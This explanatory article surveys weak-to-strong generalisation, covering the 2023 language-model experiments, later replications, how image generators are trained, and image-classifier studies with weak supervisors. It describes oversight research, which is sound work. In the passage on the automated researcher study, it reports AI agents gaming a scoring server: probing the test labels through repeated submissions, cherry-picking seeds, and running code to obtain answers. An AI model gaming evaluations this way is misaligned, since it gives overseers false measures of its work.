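# Weak-to-strong generalisation in vision and in image and video generation

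## The original experiment with language models, and how image generators are trained

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns from the flawed outputs of a less capable one and still outperforms it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect and measured it in language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Researchers have since looked for it in image classifiers and in models that rate video. They also use the term for several quite different procedures in image and video generation.

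The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's responses, and developers then train the model to give more responses like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad. Burns and colleagues asked what happens when they cannot. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, too much for any reviewer to check whether it is safe or does what was requested. People would still rate the code, and many of their ratings would be right, but nobody could tell which ones were wrong.

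Such an assistant did not exist in 2023, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They had the right answers but kept them from the large model, so they could measure exactly how well it performed. The setup is also inexpensive, since it works with any pair of models on any task with known answers and doesn't have to wait for human raters.

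Pretraining has already given the large model most of what a task requires, so Burns and colleagues had a reason to hope that it would not simply learn the mistakes in its training labels, as one would at first expect it to. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has presumably also formed some representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for, rather than teach it new ones. Bringing out an existing ability in this way is called elicitation.

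### Three training runs and a ratio

Every experiment of this kind requires a dataset with known answers and three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model.

The experimenters first fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on the true answers for half of the training data. It then predicts answers for the other half, and these predictions are the weak labels. On yes-or-no tasks the labels are usually soft, meaning that each is a probability such as 0.7 rather than a "yes" or "no". The experimenters then fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on only the weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, represents the best the large model can do on the task.

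Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling model gets 90%. A student that gets 75% has covered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so its PGR is 0.5. A student at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one at 90% would have a PGR of 1. The ratio can also fall outside that range. For example, a student at 54% would have a PGR of −0.2.

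PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report a PGR of 1537.5% for one student that learned to predict human preferences from weak labels. Such a large PGR carries almost no information about the student. If a student beats its supervisor by 1.5 points, its PGR is 15 when the ceiling is 0.1 points above the supervisor and 0.15 when the ceiling is 10 points above. A PGR therefore means little without the raw scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

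### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues ran three kinds of task on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The first consisted of 22 standard language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. The second consisted of chess puzzles in which the model has to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling on OpenAI's own data, the step in human-feedback training where a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. A reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other.

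On the language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) typically recovered about half of the gap. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing of sizes. The share of the gap recovered varied widely, though, and when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, the median PGR across the benchmarks was only about 0.25.

In chess, by contrast, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 0.4 only where supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, improved results in chess but did little on the language benchmarks and nothing for reward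 modelling.

Students did worst at reward modelling, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. An extra round of ordinary language-model training on the same conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Human-feedback training relies on reward models, so the reward-modelling results bore most directly on the original worry. The researchers concluded that naive use of human-feedback training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

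When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR, but choosing that moment requires the true answers and so amounts to cheating. More surprisingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

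### The confidence loss

If the trouble is that students pick up errors, one remedy is to give a student's own judgement some weight against the labels. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f, weak label) + α · CE(f, the student's own hard label)

Here f is the probability that the student currently gives to "yes", and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the target. The term with the weak label is ordinary training on the supervisor's predictions. The other term rounds the student's current probability to 0 or 1 and trains the student towards that answer, whether or not it matches the supervisor's label. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

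The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a blended target. Suppose the weak label is 0.7, the student's probability is 0.2, and α is 0.75. The student's hard label is 0, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Plain training would pull the student's probability up towards 0.7, but the confidence loss moves it down towards 0.175, making its "no" slightly more confident.

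Two details keep the student from simply reinforcing its own predictions. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student learned mainly from the weak labels at first. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also adjusted the rounding threshold in every batch so that exactly half of the examples came out as "yes", matching the balanced datasets. This adjustment requires a short list of possible answers with known frequencies.

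The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But with smaller students the loss did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it made little difference or hurt performance.

Most of the other methods the group tried did not help, at least in preliminary runs with little tuning. These included stronger weight decay, dropout, losses designed for noisy labels, rephrased inputs, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights). The group also tried keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when around 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70 to 80% were.

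### Where the analogy breaks

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the situation it models, both of which would tend to make the results look too good.

They called one of them imitation saliency. A future model pretrained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. When such a model is trained on human labels, it could easily learn to answer as a human rater would. The 2023 students had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's errors, and the agreement figures showed that the largest students were the worst at it. Imitation may therefore be a much greater danger with human supervisors than it was with small models.

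The other problem is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining text was written by people and contained many examples of human-level performance, very likely including questions much like those in the benchmarks. Eliciting an ability that a model's pretraining text demonstrates is probably easier than eliciting one that no person has ever written down. To partly address this, the group ran an image experiment in which AlexNet, an old classifier, supervised a student pretrained without labels.

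### Later results with language models

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with public models and looked for ways to improve on it. It used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. Four of the 25 datasets were useless because every model scored almost perfectly on them. The student beat its supervisor on all the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models or private code.

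None of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on plain training helped consistently. The team had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the process once. They also tried variants of the confidence loss, and training only on examples about which the student was unsure. Finally, they fitted simple classifiers (probes) to the large model's internal activations and used them to relabel the student's whole training set, to discard the most suspicious tenth of the weak labels, or to answer the test questions directly. The confidence loss did best, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This contradicts the 2023 results less than it may seem to, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to a stretch of the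 2023 curves where the confidence loss made little difference.

The team suggested that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's ability on such tasks. Work from 2026 gives some reason to think that more could be brought out, although its set-up differs from the original in important ways.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, return to the idea of discarding bad labels, but do not rely on the supervisor's stated confidence. They have the weak supervisor answer a separate dataset with known true answers, and record its internal state at the last word of each answer and whether the answer was right. They train a small network to predict from the internal state whether an answer is right. They then use that network to score weak labels on new, unlabelled datasets, and fine-tune the student on the labels with the highest scores.

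On multiple-choice questions, eight students trained this way scored close to the same models trained on an equal number of true answers. Five were statistically indistinguishable from that ceiling, one was better and two were worse. The paper reports this as "recovery", which is similar to PGR but measured from the student's score before any fine-tuning instead of the supervisor's score. The table below shows the difference for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student whose 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor scored 52.6%. The PGR column is calculated from the published accuracies.

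| Fine-tuning of the student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Weak labels kept by the trust function | 87.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| True answers | 87.0% | 1 | 1 |

The student already has a PGR of 0.78 without any further training, because recent models answer such questions well. PGR counts all of that existing ability as an effect of the weak supervision. Recovery is a stricter measure here, and even by that measure most of the gain came from the unfiltered labels.

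In chess, some students beat the ceiling. The most striking example was the last in a chain of models, each of which labelled puzzles for the next. It solved 48.2% of test puzzles, against about 40% for the same model trained on true answers. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles for training, while the comparison model got a random selection. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles from the unchained version of the method but replaced the weak labels with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% before. So the gain over the ceiling came mostly from the choice of examples and only slightly from the labels. The method also needs true answers for a related dataset, which a supervisor facing unfamiliar tasks might not have.

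In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, research the problem themselves, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum for findings, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, the same sort of task that had gone badly in 2023. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

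In one of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, most of the signal comes from the strong model, making it a fairly pure form of elicitation. The method searches the student's internal activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction is "better", and gives more weight to training examples on which the direction and the weak label agree. Finally, it adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and reverse properly when the two responses swap places. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they allowed a wider range of methods than the original experiment did.

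The 0.97 may overstate the agents' success, because they could submit as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a tuning set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best results, or changed one prediction at a time and inferred the true label from the change in score. On a coding task, some ran the code to get the answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are a better check. Their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the best human-tuned method's score on code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code.

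A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method. According to Wen and colleagues, it used a different one, which had scored 0.78, so nobody has yet reported a test of the best method at that scale.

Le and colleagues found that gains in preference prediction often shrank or vanished when students were tested on a different dataset from the one that supplied their weak labels. This happened even when the two datasets were of the same broad kind, such as two that both concern harmlessness. The student with the PGR of 1537.5% on its original dataset did worse than its weak supervisor on another. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning shifts the student's internal representations towards the quirks of one dataset, so they add a penalty for drifting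 from the pretrained state. With that penalty, the student was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though it still did worse than its supervisor in some tests on a different dataset.

### How an image generator learns

Apart from predicting chess moves, every task so far has involved choosing between a few options or comparing two. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work. Image generation is always such a task. Given the prompt "a dog on a beach", the generator has to produce one picture, and millions of different pictures would be acceptable.

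Diffusion models and flow-matching models, two closely related families of generator, learn to do this by removing noise. Training starts from a real image x, which to the computer is a long list of numbers, and a list of random numbers ε of the same length. A noise level t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The noisy image x_t is a weighted sum of the clean image x, with weight 1 − t, and random noise, with weight t, so it is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. (Diffusion models often use other weights, which changes none of what follows.) The denoiser, a network D, receives x_t, the noise level t and usually a text prompt, and returns an estimate of the clean image. The loss is the squared error ‖D(x_t, t) − x‖², the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the real image. Training minimises this loss over a huge number of images,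 noise levels and draws of noise.

What the ideal denoiser returns is not, as one might think, the most likely clean image. Many clean images could have produced a given x_t, some more probably than others. Let m be their average, weighted by those probabilities. For any estimate d the expected squared error splits in two:

E‖d − x‖² = ‖d − m‖² + E‖x − m‖²

The cross-term is zero because deviations from an average average to zero. The last term doesn't depend on d, and the term before it reaches its minimum, zero, when d equals m. So training with squared error pushes the denoiser towards the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

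A one-pixel image shows how the best estimate moves from an average of the possible clean images towards one of them as the noise decreases. Suppose the pixel is equally likely to be −1 (black) or +1 (white), and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The ideal estimate, which is the average clean value given x_t, is then tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t²). If x_t is 0.2 at t = 0.9, where noise dominates, the estimate is about 0.02, a mid-grey that occurs in no training image. At t = 0.2, the same noisy value gives an estimate of 0.999, because noise would very rarely move a black pixel that far.

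A generator's sampler works in small steps because applying the ideal denoiser once to pure noise would return something like the average of the whole training set. The sampler starts at t = 1 with random numbers, uses the denoiser to estimate the clean picture, and calculates which noise would account for the difference between that estimate and the current input. It then mixes the estimate and that noise again at a slightly lower noise level and repeats. The early steps settle the broad layout and the later ones fill in detail. A few dozen steps are typical, and some samplers add a little fresh noise along the way.

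Flow-matching models predict a velocity, v = x − ε, which points from the noise to the clean image. The sampler moves from level t to a lower level s by adding (t − s) · v to the current sample. (Some papers define velocity with the opposite sign and run time the other way.) Training again uses squared error, so the ideal velocity is again an average over all the pairs of image and noise that could have produced x_t. With the mixture above, v = (the denoiser's estimate − x_t) / t, so we can compute either the velocity or the denoiser's estimate from the other.

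Large generators usually work on a compressed version of an image rather than on its pixels. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, in what is called the latent space, and can turn such a grid back into an image. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colours becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. All the noising and denoising happens on this smaller grid. Video generators do much the same, with time as an extra dimension.

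### Guidance

A denoiser that merely receives a prompt tends to follow it loosely. Nearly all text-to-image systems therefore use a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out the prompt at random for a small share of the examples, so that the same network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

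guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w = 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler goes past that estimate, further from the one without the prompt. If a pixel is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a guidance weight of 4 gives 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9. The same arithmetic applies to velocities. Moderate weights make pictures match the prompt better and look cleaner but reduce variety, and high weights produce garish colours and distortions. Using a weight above 1 is a deliberate departure from the average of plausible clean images that the denoiser learned to estimate. The formula also allows the weaker of the two estimates to come from something other than a missing prompt.

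### How researchers score generated images

Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for pictures, so papers rely on several substitutes that measure different things.

Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares whole collections. An older image classifier, Inception-v3, turns every image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. Researchers compute the mean and the covariance of those numbers for a large set of generated images, often 50,000, and for a set of real ones:

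FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real · C_gen)^½)

The μ are the means, the C are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. FID rises if the pictures look wrong or if they are all alike. It does not measure whether a particular picture matches its prompt, and it depends on the number of images, so values from different papers are often not comparable. PGR still works when lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. With FIDs of 10 for the supervisor, 7 for the student and 4 for the ceiling, PGR is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5.

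GenEval tests whether generated images match their prompts, regardless of how good they look. It uses 553 short prompts, which may specify two named objects, a certain number of objects, or one object to the left of another. An object detector checks whether each image contains what the prompt specified, and the score is the share of checks that succeed, averaged over six types of prompt.

Preference scores estimate which images people will like. Researchers trained PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) on large numbers of human comparisons between generated images. Given a prompt and an image, each model returns a number that should be higher for the image people would choose. Their scales differ, so a difference of 0.2 may be large on one and trivial on another. These models are reward models for images, and they share the usual weakness of reward models. A generator trained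 directly against such a score can keep raising it through glossy textures and saturated colour, well after people stop seeing any improvement.

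## AlexNet as supervisor of a stronger image classifier

Image classification is much closer to the language benchmarks than image generation is. The model chooses one label from a fixed list and only one is correct, so accuracy and PGR work as before. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a model from 2012, as the weak supervisor in their image experiment.

The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had already learned to do this from ImageNet's training images and their true labels. It then labelled images from the separate validation set. The students trained on 40,000 of these images with AlexNet's labels and were tested on the other 10,000.

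### Students that had never seen a label

The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network on images without labels. DINO feeds different crops of the same photograph to two copies of a network and trains the first copy to match the output of the second, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. To do this, the network has to detect what the crops have in common, which is often the kind of object in the picture. One student was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other was a ViT-B/8, a larger network that uses a transformer and splits an image into a grid of patches, each 8 pixels wide.

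Burns and colleagues froze both networks and trained only a linear probe on top. The frozen network turns an image into a list of numbers h, its features (768 of them for ViT-B/8). The probe computes a score for every category:

scores = W · h + b

A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b, which together hold about 769,000 numbers for ViT-B/8, while the network beneath, with some 85 million, stays fixed. A probe cannot create new features, so it succeeds only if DINO's features already nearly separate the categories. The researchers obtained the ceiling by training the same kind of probe on true labels.

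| Student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For ViT-B/8, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. For ResNet-50, it is 4.1 / 7.1, or 57.7%, which differs from the published 57.8% only by rounding.

With AlexNet's labels, ViT-B/8 was more accurate than ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling (a lower PGR). Its ceiling is 11.2 points above ResNet-50's, but its lead with AlexNet's labels was only 3.5 points. Larger students in chess showed the same pattern. Choosing between the two image classifiers by PGR would therefore select the less accurate one.

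The experiment removes most of the pretraining leakage that complicates the language results, because DINO was pretrained without category labels. Anything it had learned about beagles or teapots was latent, and AlexNet's labels were enough to bring out much of it. Some human influence remains, because DINO learned from ImageNet's training photographs, which people had collected to illustrate those categories.

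### Why the probe does not simply copy AlexNet

Suppose AlexNet labels 57% of beagles correctly and spreads its labels for the rest across a dozen other categories. If DINO's features don't distinguish the beagles AlexNet gets wrong from those it gets right, "beagle" is still the most common label in every part of the feature space where beagles lie, so the probe will predict "beagle" for all of them. But if AlexNet labels every beagle on grass as a foxhound, and DINO's features encode grass, the probe can learn that mistake too.

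Burns and colleagues tested language models with supervisor errors that were easy to copy and with errors that were hard to copy. When they built a supervisor from a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce it exactly and barely improved on it. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were no more accurate than that supervisor's, the student did far better than its labels. In another test they wrote the weak label into each question, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The AlexNet result therefore depends on the particular pair of models, because the student's features do not easily predict AlexNet's mistakes.

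The result also comes from a student with few trainable weights. Training the whole network could make it fit more of AlexNet's errors, or let it adapt its features and do better. In language models, the researchers saw similar trends with probes and full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning scored higher. For the DINO networks, they did not try full fine-tuning and used only AlexNet as a supervisor.

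Even how the probe is trained makes a considerable difference. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) repeated the ViT-B/8 experiment with AlexNets whose last layer they had retrained, and searched over learning rates and training lengths for the probe. Their supervisors were slightly less accurate, at 54.9%, but the student reached 66.8% against a ceiling of 74.5%, which is a PGR of 61%, compared with 41.5% in 2023.

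Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, also beat the 64.2%, by changing the loss. Ordinary training minimises KL(supervisor ‖ student), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It isn't symmetric, and they minimised KL(student ‖ supervisor) instead. Their student's prediction was a weighted average of 100 linear classifiers, all on the same frozen features. For this recipe they proved that

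CE(truth, student) ≤ CE(truth, supervisor) − KL(student ‖ supervisor) + error

where CE is cross-entropy. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it still disagrees with it after training, give or take the error term. The proof assumes that some probe on the student's features could give the true answers, which the ceiling of about 75% shows is not the case here. The error term also grows with the square root of the number of categories divided by the number of classifiers, so it is a loose guarantee for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In the experiments, though, the student that disagreed more with AlexNet did have the lower loss and the higher accuracy, on ImageNet and on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset.

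PGR also depends on the quality of the supervisor. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained AlexNet's last layer for different lengths of time to get supervisors of different quality, and paired each with a DINO student. PGR was high when the supervisor came close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the supervisors got worse. This weakens the hope that weak supervision will still work when the gap between supervisor and student is very large.

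### Supervisors on unfamiliar images

In all of these experiments AlexNet labelled the same sort of photographs that it had learned from. A human supervisor may not be so lucky. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They call the general problem distribution shift: the supervisor learns from one kind of data and then has to label another. (In the language experiments where students lost their gains on a new dataset, it was the test that changed. Here the student's training and test images are of the same kind, and only the supervisor is out of its depth.)

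The researchers began with ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, to ImageNet's validation images. AlexNet labelled the damaged images, and a DINO ResNet-50 student learned from the labels. Averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds. It did worse on six kinds with the standard AlexNet as supervisor, and on most kinds with AlexNets whose last layer the researchers had retrained.

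The student usually lost by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The largest loss, just under two points, came with a distortion that imitates frosted glass. With retrained AlexNets, the supervisor classified 9.6% of those images correctly, the student 7.8% and the ceiling model 31.8%. In all 11 cases, AlexNet was right on less than a quarter of the images. Bad labels don't fully explain the losses, however, because with reduced contrast AlexNet was right only about 9% of the time and the student still did slightly better. Some distortions may cause AlexNet to make consistent mistakes that are predictable from DINO's features, but the experiment did not test this.

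The researchers then turned to three datasets in which the shift arises naturally:

- iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, and the new images come from cameras in other places.
- Camelyon17 contains slides of lymph-node tissue that may show a tumour, and the new slides come from another hospital.
- FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, and the new images come from another period.

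AlexNet learned from each dataset's ordinary training images. The student, a DINO ViT-B/8 with a linear classifier, learned from AlexNet's labels on 70% of the unfamiliar images. Another 20% were for testing and the last 10% for tuning. Plain weak-to-strong training recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap on these datasets, and on FMoW the student scored slightly below AlexNet.

### Several supervisors at once

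Several weak supervisors may work better than one if the most reliable can be identified for each image. Liu and Alahi had already tried this on ordinary ImageNet with up to eight AlexNets, each specialising in 125 of the categories. Their student, which used features from DINO's successor DINOv2, was first trained on labels from a generalist. For each image, Liu and Alahi then picked the specialist whose label was closest to the student's current prediction, discarded labels that differed too much from it, and trained the student again. Always picking the right specialist would have made the labels over 5 points more accurate with each doubling of the number of supervisors, and choosing by the student's predictions achieved about two-thirds of that gain. PGR improved by more than 15% compared with using a single supervisor.

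Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN (for "robust adaptive weighting"), needs no specialists. Its supervisors are several AlexNets, usually three, that differ only in the random seed of their training. On familiar images such near-copies perform almost equally well, but on unfamiliar ones their accuracy varies much more, so it pays to find the good ones. RAVEN trains the student on a blend of their predictions:

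label(x) = θ₁ · f₁(x) + θ₂ · f₂(x) + θ₃ · f₃(x)

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the supervisors' predicted probabilities for image x, and the weights θ add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights along with the student's classifier, without using true labels. The loss is θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + θ₃C₃, where each C is the cross-entropy between one supervisor's labels and the student's current predictions. If the values of C are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, moving weight to the supervisor with 1.0 lowers the loss. Training therefore shifts weight towards the supervisor whose labels best match the student's predictions.

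This could easily go wrong at the start, when the student's classifier is close to random and agreement with it is uninformative. For the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, RAVEN keeps the weights equal and uses only the images on which all the supervisors give the same answer. It then adds the remaining images and lets the weights change. In most runs, the supervisor that was most accurate on the new images ended up with the largest weight. The reasoning behind the method assumes that the supervisors' average resembles the best supervisor. If most of them shared a mistake, their agreement would reinforce it.

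The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs, with three supervisors for both the equal-weight ensemble and RAVEN.

| Dataset | AlexNet | Plain training | Confidence loss | Equal-weight ensemble | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
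| ImageNet (no shift) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

Among methods using at most three supervisors, RAVEN did best on all three shifted datasets, with an average PGR of 16.1%. The equal-weight ensemble averaged 10.4%, the 2023 confidence loss 2.8%, and a version of that loss that sets its balance for each image 2.4%. The paper's headline gain of 55% is the relative increase in PGR over the ensemble. In accuracy, RAVEN's lead is a little over 2 points, and it still leaves more than four-fifths of the gap unrecovered. With five to seven supervisors, its PGR rose to 19.3%, against 12.5% for an adaptation of Liu and Alahi's method with the same number. On ordinary ImageNet, which was in-distribution for the supervisors, the confidence loss did slightly better than RAVEN with three supervisors.

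More than half of RAVEN's improvement over plain training comes from having three supervisors, since weighting them equally raises PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%. Learned weights raise it to 14.3%, and the easy start adds the rest. The researchers also trained students on only the most accurate supervisor, which they identified using the true labels. This gave 15.0%, so RAVEN did at least as well as picking the best supervisor in hindsight.

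Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that three AlexNets with different seeds are a poor stand-in for a group of people with different training and experience. When they trained each AlexNet on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, RAVEN was still ahead on average, but its PGR dropped to 10.5%.

### Backgrounds that give the answer away

A supervisor can also make more systematic errors by learning a shortcut. If nearly every waterbird in its training photographs is on water, it may learn to recognise water instead of the bird. This is called a spurious correlation, because the background goes with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a strong student would inherit the shortcut.

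Two proportions matter in their analysis. One is the share of minority images, such as waterbirds on land, in the labelled data from which the supervisor learns; call it a. The other is the share of minority images among those that the supervisor labels for the student; call it b. Liu and colleagues worked out the expected errors for a simplified regression problem. Suppose that the test set is half minority images, that the supply of weakly labelled images is unlimited, and that the two models' features represent the background in unrelated ways. Then, up to a common factor,

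supervisor's error = p + (0.5 − a)² · D

student's error = 1 + (b − a)² · D

D measures how sharply the supervisor's features separate minority images from the rest. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the background. If a and b are equal, the student's second term disappears and the student always beats its supervisor. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the supervisor's error is p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D, so the student does worse once D exceeds 12.5 · (p − 1), however many weak labels it gets.

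To test this on real images, the researchers took five pretrained vision networks, froze them, and trained only the classification layers. The ten possible pairs gave them supervisors and students of varying strength. They used four datasets with built-in shortcuts:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 5% |
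| BFFHQ | Attributes of a face | Link between age and gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background typical of the object | 0% |

When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more over it as the share of minority images in their own training set rose, in 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor had learned from the skewed original data, giving the student a balanced set of images made its gain smaller in 32 of the 40 combinations. A supervisor that relies on the background tends to mislabel waterbirds on land, and a balanced set contains many more of them, so balancing can reduce the student's gain even though it is a standard way to stop models from learning shortcuts.

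The researchers' remedy is to train the student a second time, on only the images about which it is most confident after the first round. They also replace cross-entropy with a gentler loss:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a weak label with p = 0.01 produces a loss of about 1.4, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy, so weak labels to which the student gives a low probability have less influence.

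The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 tests, which covered both a skewed supervisor with balanced images for the student and the reverse. The mean relative improvement over plain weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by a relative 21%, and the method did better than the 2023 confidence loss. With a skewed supervisor, the selected images come almost entirely from the majority group. The student therefore trains on fewer images of waterbirds on land, which partly explains why it gets better at recognising them, since the labels removed were so often wrong. Nobody has to mark which images belong to the minority, but the method has settings to tune, and the researchers took any validation images they needed from the balanced test data, which would not be available to a supervisor with only skewed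 data.

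## A loss that weighs the weak labels image by image

The 2023 confidence loss gives a student's own prediction the same weight on every example in a batch. But a student may be nearly certain about one photograph and almost guessing at the next, so it seems natural to vary the weight from image to image. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed AdaptConf ("adaptive confidence"), a loss that does this for image classifiers.

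### The weight and its direction

AdaptConf keeps both terms of the original loss and replaces the fixed weight α with a number b(x), which depends on the image x:

L = (1 − b(x)) · CE(f, weak label) + b(x) · CE(f, the student's own hard label)

Here f is the student's list of probabilities for all the categories, and its hard label is the category with the highest one. Guo and colleagues define the weight as

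b(x) = exp(CE(f, student's hard label)) / [exp(CE(f, student's hard label)) + exp(CE(f, supervisor's hard label))]

They reason that a model is confident when its probabilities lie close to its hard label, and that a confident model is more likely to be right. The weight is therefore meant to favour the student's answer when the student is sure of it, and the weak label when the student is unsure.

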